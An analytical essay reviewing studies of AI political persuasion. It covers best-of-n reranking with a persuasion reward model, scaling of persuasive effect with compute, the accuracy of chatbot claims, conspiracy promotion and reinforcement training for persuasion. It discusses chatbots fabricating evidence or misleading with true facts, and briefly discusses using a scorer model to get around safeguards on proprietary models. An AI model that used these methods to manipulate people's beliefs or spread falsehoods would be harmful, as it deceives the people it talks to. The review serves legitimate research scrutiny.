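Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is exact when the possible outputs form a continuum and no two have the same score, as in the derivation above. But a language model has a finite number of possible replies, and a likely one can appear several times among the drafts. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most make the better answer certain,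 so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts there are. The formula gives 1.57 nats for 12 drafts and grows without limit as drafts are added. The bound was also loose for a real model answering "What is the capital of France?", where replies vary little.

For longer replies, the formula is usually very accurate. A paragraph about home insulation, for example, has so many possible wordings that the generator will almost never write the same one twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 12 drafts and no reply more probable than one in a million, the error is less than 0.0003 nats.

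Tied scores would be a more likely cause of error here. The supplement doesn't specify how finely the reward model scored the drafts. If it gave only whole numbers, many of the 12 drafts would tie, since their true effects probably differ by less than a point. Choosing randomly among tied drafts would reduce both the divergence and the gain.

Beirami and colleagues also put a limit on how often the selected reply beats a random one. If n drafts go to the selector and one more is set aside, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score. The selected reply therefore wins with probability n/(n + 1), or slightly less if there are ties, which is 92% for 12 drafts. But these wins are judged by the reward model's own scores. If the correlation between scores and true effects is 0.3, the selected reply is more persuasive than a random one only about 64% of the time, under the normal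 assumptions used earlier. A developer who tests the system with its own reward model will therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

### From one turn to a whole conversation

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two ways of conducting a conversation is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. The participant's messages add nothing to this sum, because she responds to the same words in the same way whether or not the system selected them. Beirami and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for a model that selects a long text block by block, and each chatbot reply can be treated as a block. Seven turns with 12 drafts each therefore add up to at most 7 × 1.57, or about 11 nats. With 20 drafts, the limit is about 14 nats. Both limits are slightly lower if the chatbot sent its opening message without selection, which is possible because the supplement describes selection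 as happening after each participant message.

Eleven nats is a large change, about the same divergence as choosing the best of 160,000 complete conversations. Choosing among 12 drafts can make a given reply at most 12 times as likely, and this limit multiplies from turn to turn. A particular sequence of seven replies to the same messages can therefore become up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely. Conversations that the generator would almost never have produced can become fairly common, even though each reply is chosen from only 12 ordinary drafts.

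This accumulation makes selection at each turn so efficient, but it may also make the reward model's predictions less reliable. By the sixth turn, the model scores replies in conversations that already contain five selected replies, and few of its training conversations from the first experiment looked like that.

### Why the best reply now may not be best overall

The system chooses greedily, taking the highest-scoring reply at each turn without planning later turns. But the scores are predictions for the end of the conversation, so a question that changes nobody's mind immediately can still get a high one. Beirami and colleagues mention that selecting text in blocks likewise requires the score of an unfinished text to reflect the expected value of the finished one.

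If the predictions were exact, greedy selection would do at least as well on average as no selection, because selection at each turn would raise the expected outcome or leave it unchanged. It could still miss the best plan, because the predictions assume that later replies will be generated without selection, but the system will select those too.

For example, suppose the chatbot can either present a fact, with a predicted final shift of 10.0 points, or ask the woman which bills worry her most, with a predicted shift of 9.8. After the fact, the chatbot's next drafts would all be about equally persuasive, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After her answer to the question, they would vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With perfect scores and 12 drafts at the next turn, the fact leads to 10.0 + 1.63 × 0.2, or about 10.3 points, and the question to 9.8 + 1.63 × 0.6, or about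 10.8. Greedy selection picks the fact and ends up almost half a point lower. More generally, it undervalues replies, such as questions, that give the chatbot more varied options later.

Developers could reduce this problem by training a new reward model on conversations that used selection, so that its predictions take later selection into account. The second experiment assigned about 12,000 people to such conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues describe a reward model trained only on the first experiment.

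The system could also look ahead by simulating the participant's answer to each of the 12 drafts, writing 12 possible follow-ups to each answer, and judging the original draft by the best follow-up. This would take 144 extra drafts at every turn, and searching a whole seven-turn conversation this way would be impossible. The reward model could supply the simulated answers, since it also learned to predict the participant's next message. But any mistake in a simulated answer would carry over into the choice of reply, and because the drafts differ by less than a point, even a small mistake could cancel the benefit.

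People who leave early create a different problem, which planning ahead wouldn't solve. They never report a final attitude, so the reward model can't learn from them which replies drive people away. Among the developer post-trained models in the second experiment, 4.1% of participants dropped out with selection and 2.8% without it. Across both experiments, dropout was higher with selection in all six comparisons between otherwise identical conditions, although most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants were paid to finish the survey. Outside an experiment, people can leave whenever they like, so a system would also need to predict whether a reply will keep them in the conversation.

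## How do the gains from selection compare with those from larger models?

Selection by the reward model made open-weight models 2.32pp more persuasive. For developer post-trained models, the gain averaged 0.63pp across the second and third experiments. People can also try to make a chatbot more persuasive by using a larger language model. To measure how much that helps, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 base models. The largest took roughly 64,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest.

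### How persuasion grows with scale

The researchers measured scale by effective compute, which they define as the total number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, FLOPs for short) used in pre-training. Their figures for open-weight models match a standard approximation,

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Other researchers often use "effective compute" for a figure that also gives credit for better algorithms, but this one doesn't.

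They then estimated each base model's persuasive effect against the control group and fitted a line,

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

with an adjustment for differences between the three experiments. The slope b is the number of percentage points gained each time compute rises tenfold. Because of the logarithm, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

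| Models | Number | Gain per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All base models | 17 | 1.59pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned | 10 | 1.83pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developer post-trained | 7 | 0.32pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The chat-tuned models give the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale, because all ten had the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among the developer post-trained models, scale and post-training vary together, and the slope of persuasion against scale could well be zero. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the same persuasive effect, 8.45pp, although GPT-4o probably took about 15 times as much compute.

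The compute figures for most of the closed models are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure for GPT-4.5 is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, because industry insiders suggested that ratio. Random errors in these figures would flatten the slope. But by a rough calculation, errors of a factor of two would flatten it by only about a tenth, so differences in post-training seem a better explanation. With seven models, one or two unusual ones can also change the result a lot.

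Even for the chat-tuned models, a straight line may not fit quite right. A flexible curve predicted left-out models somewhat better, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. Results for individual models suggest that the gains shrink for the largest models. From the smallest Qwen model to the one with 32 billion parameters, the effect rose by about 3pp per tenfold increase in compute. From there to Llama 405B, it rose by only about 0.8pp per tenfold increase, though the two models come from different families and the estimates are noisy.

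### Selection gains in units of compute

Dividing a gain by the slope gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would produce the same gain. These conversions are simple arithmetic on the published estimates, and the researchers don't report them. For open-weight models,

10^(2.32 / 1.83) ≈ 19,

so selection was worth about as much as 19 times the pre-training compute. Uncertainty in the slope alone makes this anything from 11 to 43 times. For developer post-trained models, the pooled slope gives

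10^(0.63 / 1.59) ≈ 2.5.

The second conversion is less reliable because the pooled slope mostly reflects the chat-tuned models. With the developer models' slope of 0.32, the 0.63pp gain would be equivalent to using about 90 times the compute, and if their true slope is zero, no amount of compute would match it. A large compute equivalent can therefore result from either a large gain from selection or a small gain from scaling.

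The choice of slope matters for open-weight models too. The second experiment tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger model was trained with about 50 times as much compute and, without selection, was 1.71pp more persuasive, a slope of 1.0pp per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 2.32pp gain would be equivalent to about 200 times the compute. The same two models differed more in the first experiment, which implied a slope of about 2pp and would reduce that estimate to about 14 times the compute.

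### A small model with selection against a large one without

The second experiment also compared the models directly, without relying on the fitted line. The 8B model with selection had a persuasive effect of 8.97pp, against 7.64pp for the plain 405B model. The sample sizes imply a standard error of about 0.5pp for the difference, so the smaller model's 1.33pp lead is unlikely to be chance. Another table in the supplement lists the plain 405B model at 8.10pp, apparently from a larger set of conversations, which would make the lead 0.87pp and less certain.

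The winning system took slightly more pre-training compute than the losing one, counting both of its models. The small model that wrote the replies took only a fiftieth of the large model's compute, but the reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose estimated pre-training compute is almost the same as that of Llama 405B. Comparing only the models that wrote the replies would therefore be misleading.

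When the August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the replies on its own, it reached 8.55pp in the same experiment, which is statistically hard to distinguish from 8.97pp. Anyone able to fine-tune GPT-4o as a scorer could therefore have got nearly the same result by asking it to persuade people, provided it complied.

That condition is the main argument for the small model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people with limited computing resources could use such methods to bypass the safeguards on the largest proprietary models. A scorer doesn't have to write propaganda, so a rule against writing it might not stop someone from using a closed model as a scorer. But the scorer in the experiments depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI can refuse customers. An open-weight scorer would remove this dependence. The experiments didn't test an open-weight scorer, or one as small as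 the model writing the replies, so they don't show whether the whole system could run on modest hardware.

Selection also uses compute for every reply, whereas pre-training uses it once. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so twelve drafts from the 8B model take about a quarter of the operations of one equally long reply from the 405B model (12 × 8 = 96 billion parameters, against 405 billion). Scoring the drafts may take many more. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's size, but if it were as large as the 405B model, reading twelve drafts would take about twelve times the operations of writing one reply with the 405B model. A campaign that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for its pre-training, so the compute per reply matters more to it than the 19-fold equivalent.

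Training the reward model also took around 8,400 hours of participants' time, for 56,283 conversations of about nine minutes each. But the same reward model can be used with many different chatbots, and selection can be combined with a larger model. The 405B model with selection reached 9.76pp, more than either model size achieved without it.

### What the two GPT-4o releases add

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that post-training can increase persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in compute. This claim is based on a comparison of two releases of GPT-4o. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version was 3.50pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while the pooled slope predicts a gain of 3.19pp from 100 times the compute of current frontier models. The paper uses "post-training" for both selection with the reward model and the training that developers do before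 a release, so readers could mistakenly credit the reward model with this result.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed between the two releases. The researchers' reward model can't explain the gap, since selection raised the August version's effect by only 0.27pp in the same experiment. According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure does appear to come from selection, since it matches the 8B model's rise from 5.93pp to 8.97pp.

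The 3.50pp figure includes conversations both with and without selection. Without selection, the gap between the releases was 3.15pp, almost exactly the predicted gain from 100 times the compute. That prediction could range from 2.1pp to 4.3pp given the uncertainty in the slope, and it extends the line well beyond the largest model tested. The results suggest that the new release gained about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would bring, but they don't show that it gained more.

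The comparison assumes that both releases had the same pre-training, which outsiders can't check. They can for Qwen1.5-72B, which was in the first experiment, because Alibaba published both the pre-trained model and a chat model with its own post-training. Alibaba's chat version had an effect of 8.68pp, against 6.26pp for the version that Hackenburg and colleagues chat-tuned. The difference of 2.42pp is about three standard errors, and the slope for chat-tuned models predicts the same gain from about 21 times the compute.

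But extensive post-training by a developer doesn't always help. In the first experiment, Llama 405B with only the researchers' simple chat-tuning was about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o (8.70pp against 8.43pp), and the two models had nearly the same estimated compute. So there is fairly good evidence that post-training can matter as much as a large increase in scale, but we don't know which part of the training is responsible. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Alibaba used a persuasion reward model.

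### Larger models writing single messages

An earlier experiment found a limit to how much scale can increase persuasion when a model writes a single message instead of holding a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, a preprint of work that *PNAS* published in 2025. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policies. Participants read one message or none, then rated their support for the policy.

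The effect rose by 2.9pp for each tenfold increase in parameters (1.26pp per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count). Yet the two frontier models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the messages' length, readability, and moral and emotional language, but only a "task completion" score reliably predicted persuasion. The score ran from 0 to 3, with a point each for mostly correct English, staying on topic, and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. The frontier models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from larger models.

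This explanation is plausible for models as small as 70 million parameters, which often can't write a coherent argument. It is still tentative, because Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and something they didn't measure could be related to both model size and task completion.

The slopes alone don't show whether scale matters more in conversation. The 2.9pp for single messages is per tenfold increase in parameters, while the 1.83pp for conversations is per tenfold increase in compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. If a developer increases both parameters and training text tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold, so 2.9pp becomes about 1.5pp per tenfold increase in compute. The single-message study also included much smaller models, where the gains are largest.

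Results for individual models suggest that size matters in conversation. Llama 405B was 3.26pp more persuasive there than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A small model may write one competent argument but struggle to answer objections over seven turns. If so, the gains from size would also level off in conversation, but at a larger model size than for single arguments, which would fit the flattening among the largest chat-tuned models.

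Switching from written messages to conversation increased persuasion by an amount comparable to the effect of a very large increase in model scale. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points.

### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models still persuade people well without any selection. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on British adults between October 2025 and May 2026. The average effect was about 13.9pp in the first two experiments. The models beat elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses, by 4.6pp.

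The study doesn't describe using a reward model or choosing among drafts. Every model was prompted to use facts and evidence, the best strategy in the earlier experiments. The result therefore can't show whether selection still helps models of this generation.

The difference between 13.9pp and the March 2025 GPT-4o's 11.76pp also isn't good evidence that models improved, because the older figure is an average over eight persuasion strategies. In that experiment, the information strategy was about 3pp more persuasive than the average of all eight, so the March 2025 GPT-4o would probably have reached almost 15pp if it had always used facts. On this rough estimate, the 2026 models weren't more persuasive than the best one from a year earlier.

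Other differences make even the adjusted comparison uncertain. The new study covered only ten policies, which the debaters chose because they expected to argue them well, whereas the earlier experiment used 697. The new study's conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes, and its 13.9pp average includes a version of ChatGPT-4o. These differences could hide a real improvement, and the simplest way to find out would be to test an old and a new model side by side on the same policies. The new study can't extend the scaling curve either, because the developers of these models haven't disclosed their training compute.

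One of its experiments does show how much persuasiveness can change while the models stay the same. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the chatbots to about the debaters' message length and writing speed, the persuasive effect fell by 4.2pp, more than the pooled slope predicts from a hundredfold reduction in compute.

Most of the effect was also temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp. The scaling slopes and compute equivalents are all based on attitudes measured immediately after the conversation, and nobody seems to have tested whether the extra persuasion from a larger model or from selection lasts longer than the rest of the effect.

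## What do the selected replies contain, and are they accurate?

With selection, the open-weight models made more factual claims, and a slightly smaller share of them was accurate. For the developer post-trained models, neither change was clearly different from zero.

### How the researchers counted and checked claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the fact-checkable claims in every message the chatbots wrote in the persuasive conversations. A statement about the size of an insulation grant would count, but an appeal to our duty to future generations would not. The 668,823 messages contained 466,769 claims, about 0.7 per message. The researchers call the number of claims in a conversation its information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers'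 threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

To test this procedure, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. The average of their answers correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.87 for the number of claims and r = 0.84 for accuracy. The fact-checkers' answers correlated less with each other (r = 0.78 and r = 0.67), so the automated ratings seem about as good as one expert's.

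Agreement is probably higher in this sample than it would be for ordinary messages, because the researchers chose messages spread evenly from no claims to ten and from completely false to completely true, and a wide range raises correlations. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, without selection by a reward model, so the test doesn't show how reliable the ratings are for Llama's replies or for replies that a reward model has picked.

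### What selection changed

The table gives the change from adding each method, with 95% intervals.

| Method and models | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, open-weight | +1.15 (1.00 to 1.31) | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| Selection, developer post-trained, second experiment | +0.11 (−0.35 to 0.58) | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
| Selection, developer post-trained, third experiment | +0.32 (−0.01 to 0.65) | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |
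| SFT, open-weight | +0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |

For developer models, the second experiment was too small to rule out a loss of accuracy as large as the one in open-weight models, but the third experiment rules it out.

Selection lowered accuracy by 2.22pp and also increased the number of claims. Conversations in the second experiment contained about five claims on average across the eight strategies, and about 75% of the plain Llama models' claims were accurate. If those models also made five claims per conversation, about 1.25 were inaccurate. With selection they would make 6.15 claims, and about 1.67 would be inaccurate, an increase of a third. If selection left the original five claims unchanged, 37% of the added claims were inaccurate, compared with 25% of the original ones. That would fit AISI's suggestion that models which make more and more claims eventually run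 out of reliably accurate facts.

The accuracy figures leave out conversations without any claims, which made up about a quarter of conversations with open-weight models. Selection may have added a claim or two to conversations that would otherwise have had none, which would bring them into the average. So part of the 2.22pp difference could come from comparing different sets of conversations.

Unlike selection, SFT clearly raised accuracy but produced no significant gain in persuasion. The accuracy gain probably arose because many of the example conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than Llama in the first experiment (85% of claims against 69% to 74%). Llama may have learned GPT-4o's way of handling facts along with its style. Selection by itself lowered accuracy, but if the two effects simply add up, a model with both SFT and selection would be about 2.7pp more accurate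 than the plain model, as well as more persuasive.

### Does more information explain the gain?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that information density is a key reason why some chatbots persuade better than others. Their main evidence comes from the eight persuasion strategies. The researchers assigned these to chatbots at random, so they could compare the average number of claims under each strategy with the average final attitude. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

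If that slope also holds for selection, the extra claims account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35pp

of the 2.32pp gain, or about 15%. The slope was steeper in the second experiment, where fitting a simple line to the eight strategies gives about 0.38. This raises the estimate to 0.44pp, which is still less than a fifth of the gain.

The slope may not hold for the selected replies, because a strategy changes much more than the number of claims. In the third experiment, chatbots told to show that other people agreed with the policy made 12 claims per conversation, while chatbots simply told to be persuasive made 4.3 but were 0.91pp more persuasive. The kind of claim evidently matters, and a reward model could choose replies whose facts are more relevant but not much more numerous.

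The paper also estimates that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all conditions, which seems hard to reconcile with 15%. The 44% comes from a different calculation. The researchers first used a machine-learning model to predict the number of claims in each condition, meaning each combination of experiment, chatbot, training method, strategy and personalization. They then tested how much this prediction helped to explain participants' final attitudes, compared with a prediction of persuasion made directly from the same conditions:

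share explained = (R² with claims − R² baseline) / (R² upper bound − R² baseline).

R² is the share of variance that a regression explains. The baseline regression uses only initial attitudes and the experiment, and the upper-bound regression adds the direct prediction of persuasion.

The 44% measures how closely persuasion follows the number of claims across every condition, including very weak models, frontier models and strategies that differ by up to 20 claims. The 15% is an estimate of how much the additional claims contributed to one improvement. Both can be correct, because persuasion can follow the number of claims across all conditions even if one improvement came mostly from something else. The 44% may also partly reflect other things that tend to accompany more claims, since a better model may both know more facts and explain them more clearly.

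Participants' reports suggest a larger role for information. After the conversation, they rated the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. Selection raised this rating by 3.28 points in open-weight models, and across strategies each point was associated with 0.40pp more persuasion. Multiplying the two gives 1.3pp, more than half of the persuasion gain from selection. This could be an overestimate, because people who have changed their minds may assume they learned something. But the higher rating could also mean that the facts in the selected replies were more useful, which a count of claims would miss.

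The selected and rejected drafts answer the same message from the same person, so any consistent difference between them must reflect the reward model's preferences. Researchers could compare the two sets by counting the claims in each and checking how often the drafts address the person's last objection.

### Do inaccurate claims persuade people?

The most persuasive conditions were often the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information strategy, it made about 28 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For Grok-3, the share of accurate claims fell from 73% to 45%. This could be because false claims are more persuasive, as when the chatbot invents exactly the statistic it needs. Or a chatbot that makes more claims may make more mistakes.

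Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling Llama 405B to use fabricated information. With this prompt, the share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information strategy. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, but this difference was not significant (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28).

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed what the chatbot did. At around nine claims per conversation, a rise of 2.51 percentage points in the share of inaccurate claims amounts to one more inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations. The result shows that telling this model to fabricate did little to make it more persuasive, but not how persuasive a chatbot would be if half its claims were well-chosen fabrications.

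The researchers also regressed average attitude change on the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate claims, across all conditions. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31pp more attitude change, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. In the second experiment, the figures were 0.49pp and 0.14pp, but the difference was not significant. No experiment showed a significant advantage for inaccurate claims.

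These comparisons are between whole conditions, and conditions with many inaccurate claims often used weaker models. This was an obvious problem in the first experiment, where each inaccurate claim appeared to reduce persuasion by more than 2pp. The smallest models were both inaccurate and unpersuasive, so the regression can't separate the effect of inaccuracy from the effect of model size. Still, the evidence so far suggests that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion, at least for political issues where both sides have true facts available.

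### When the chatbot has to argue for something false

The situation is different when the chatbot's position is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

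Standard GPT-4o, when allowed to invent evidence, raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale if it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points if it argued against it. In the next study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims for the conspiracy that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief fell to 4.55 points. Arguing against the conspiracy still lowered belief by 11.0 points, not significantly less than before.

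The instruction made GPT-4o promote the conspiracy less often and less effectively. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the conspiracy, it didn't, often because it ended up presenting facts against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it had only 64% of its previous effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the total drop in persuasive effect.

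The study of the accuracy instruction was exploratory, and its participants came from a separate, younger sample (48 on average, compared with 59), so the comparison with the earlier study isn't randomized. More importantly, the study tested prompting, which changes everything the chatbot writes, whereas a reward model can only choose among the chatbot's drafts. The study still suggests that requiring a chatbot to be accurate makes it only slightly less persuasive when the facts support its position, but much less persuasive when they don't.

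### Adding accuracy to the selection rule

A developer could use accuracy as a filter, so that the system sends the draft with the highest persuasion score among those with no inaccurate claims. To find it, the system could check the drafts one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and stop at the first one that passes. If none of the 12 passes, it could ask the language model for new drafts.

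Alternatively, accuracy could be a second term in the score:

s(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × e(y),

where e(y) is the number of inaccurate claims in the reply and λ is how many points of predicted attitude shift the developer will give up to avoid one. Suppose one draft scores 10.5 and contains an inaccurate claim, while another scores 10.2 and contains none. With λ = 0.2, the first draft still wins, by 10.3 to 10.2. With λ = 0.5, the second wins. The filter is the same rule with an infinitely large λ. If the reward model is well calibrated, the scores of 12 drafts usually differ by less than a point, so even λ = 1 would act almost like a filter.

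Penalising the number of inaccurate claims is safer than rewarding the share of accurate ones, because a chatbot could raise that share by adding trivial facts to a reply that contains a false statistic. But the penalty also favours replies that make no factual claims.

Nobody seems to have tested either rule with a persuasion reward model, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasiveness would be lost. The open-weight models averaged 1.25 inaccurate claims over seven replies, so about 84% of drafts would contain none if the errors occur independently. Filtering out the rest would leave about 10 of the 12 drafts. If accuracy is unrelated to the persuasion score, this would reduce the gain from selection by only about 6%, or a little over 0.1pp.

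The filter would reduce the gain from selection more for a chatbot that makes many claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o made about 10.5 inaccurate claims per conversation under the information strategy, or 1.5 per reply. Only about 22% of its drafts would pass, leaving four or five out of 20, and the gain from selection would fall by around 40%. Removing the inaccurate claims could also make the chatbot less persuasive. The persuasive effect would fall by about 3pp if each of the 10.5 claims adds 0.30pp, but by close to zero if inaccurate claims add almost nothing, as the regression for the third experiment suggests.

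These estimates assume a perfect fact-checker. With a real one, selection could favour false claims that the checker misses, for the same reason that it favours replies the reward model overrates.

Even a perfect check of each claim wouldn't stop a chatbot from misleading people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 11.5 points when standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy. A chatbot can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. Catching this would require judging whether the whole reply leaves an accurate impression, which is probably harder to automate than checking single claims. Even for single claims, the two professional fact-checkers' ratings correlated at only 0.67.

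## What changes when the model is reinforced instead of reranked?

Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model only to rerank replies, not to update a chatbot's weights by reinforcement learning. Nobody else seems to have trained a chatbot this way on measured changes in political attitudes either, so the evidence on reinforcement comes from theory and from experiments with other outcomes, mainly clicks and approval.

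### The usual objective

Reinforcement learning for language models usually looks for the weights that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π′ ‖ π),

where r(x, y) is again the reward model's score, π is the original model and π′ is the model in training. The first term is the average score of the new model's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, in the same nats as before. β sets the price of that movement. If scores are in points of predicted attitude shift and β is 0.1, one more nat of change is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by at least 0.1 points.

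The penalty is needed because the reward model learned only from ordinary chatbot replies. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards whatever reply scores highest, even gibberish that the reward model overrates.

The best possible solution has a known form:

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If one reply scores Δ points higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(Δ/β).

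If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, reinforcement raises the average score by 0.20²/β per turn and moves the model by 0.20²/(2β²) nats. The results for open-weight models imply this standard deviation if the reward model is well calibrated. With β = 0.12, the gain is 0.33 points, the same as from choosing the best of 12 drafts. Reinforcement moves the model by 1.4 nats, compared with 1.57 for selection.

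So for the same gain, selection moves the replies only slightly further from the original model than ideal training would. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) similarly finds that best-of-n is essentially the best policy for a given KL divergence when policies are measured by their chance of beating a reply from the original model.

The two methods diverge at larger gains. Halving β doubles the gain to 0.67 points per turn, at 5.6 nats, and the trained model still writes only one draft per turn. Selection would need more than 1,000 drafts for the same gain. But this assumes that the reward model is still accurate on replies it has almost never seen, which is doubtful.

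### Cost, access and drift

With selection, the system has to generate and score 12 or 20 drafts for every reply. A reinforced model writes one draft and needs no reward model to score it, but it has to be trained first. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each round of training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta took 256 high-end GPUs one to two days. Training ran for about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128 and four drafts per prompt, which is roughly 5 million drafts if each batch held 128 prompts. Choosing among 12 drafts per reply would generate the same number in about 61,000 seven-turn conversations, and this comparison leaves out the compute needed to update the weights. The second political experiment had only about 12,000 conversations with selection, so reranking probably took much less compute than reinforcement would have.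 For a service with millions of users, reinforcement would take less.

Selection also works without access to the weights. The researchers could use GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 only as services, but they could still ask for 20 drafts and send one. Reinforcement requires the weights, or a developer willing to do the training, and has to be repeated for every new chatbot.

But reinforcement may be more useful than reranking for misuse. Once someone had used a reward model on OpenAI's servers to reinforce an open-weight chatbot, they would no longer depend on OpenAI and could copy the chatbot freely.

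Reinforcement can also move a model further from its usual behaviour than selection can. Choosing the best of 12 drafts makes a reply at most 12 times as likely, but the formula for reinforcement has no such limit. With β = 0.12, a one-in-a-million reply that scores two points above average would become about 80% of what the model writes.

In practice, training might never reach that reply, because the model learns only from replies it draws. But training can get there gradually. If a slightly unusual reply scores well, training makes it common, and more unusual variations on it then start to appear among the drafts. Selection can't progress this way, because it draws from the same unchanged generator every time.

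Reinforcement could also teach a chatbot to plan, because training on the outcome of whole conversations can reward a question that only helps two turns later. But this requires an audience that replies during training, and using people is slow and expensive.

Most recent work on persuasion therefore uses language models as the audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model against a simulated listener with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, and the gains held with simulated listeners built on other developers' models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also used GRPO, with rewards from a simulated listener and a model acting as judge. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained the simulated listener instead of the persuader.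 *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* measured people's attitudes, but only to test the finished models.

### Training a model to imitate its own best replies

A developer can also take a middle route between selection and full reinforcement. The model drafts n replies at each point in many conversations, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring reply each time, then fine-tunes the model to imitate these replies. The trained model then writes replies of roughly best-of-n quality in a single draft.

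*BoNBoN Alignment* describes this as the most obvious option. It also considers training on pairs of the best and worst drafts, which uses some of the information that plain imitation throws away. *BOND* (2024) instead trains the model to match the whole distribution of best-of-n replies, and repeats the process. *Faster WIND* (2024) studies how to speed up such repeated training. In its approach, the model that supplies the drafts can be updated gradually during training.

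Repeating the cycle of selection and imitation multiplies the effective number of drafts. Let u again be the share of the original model's replies that score lower than a given reply. After one round of perfect imitation, a new draft scores below that reply with probability uⁿ. The best of n new drafts does so with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, which is u to the power n². Two rounds with 12 drafts are therefore equivalent to picking the best of 144 original drafts, and three rounds to picking the best of 1,728. Real imitation is imperfect, so the gains would be smaller, but the cap of 12 on how many times more likely a reply can become no longer holds.

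Hackenburg and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning looks similar, but its examples were much weaker because the surprisingly large attitude shifts used to select them were mostly noise. Suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of two points, while individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 15. The quarter of conversations they kept would then be only about a third of a point more persuasive than average, so even perfect imitation could hardly have produced a measurable gain. Replies chosen by the reward model should be much better examples, because the model is trained on tens of thousands of outcomes and its scores don't depend on one person's answer.

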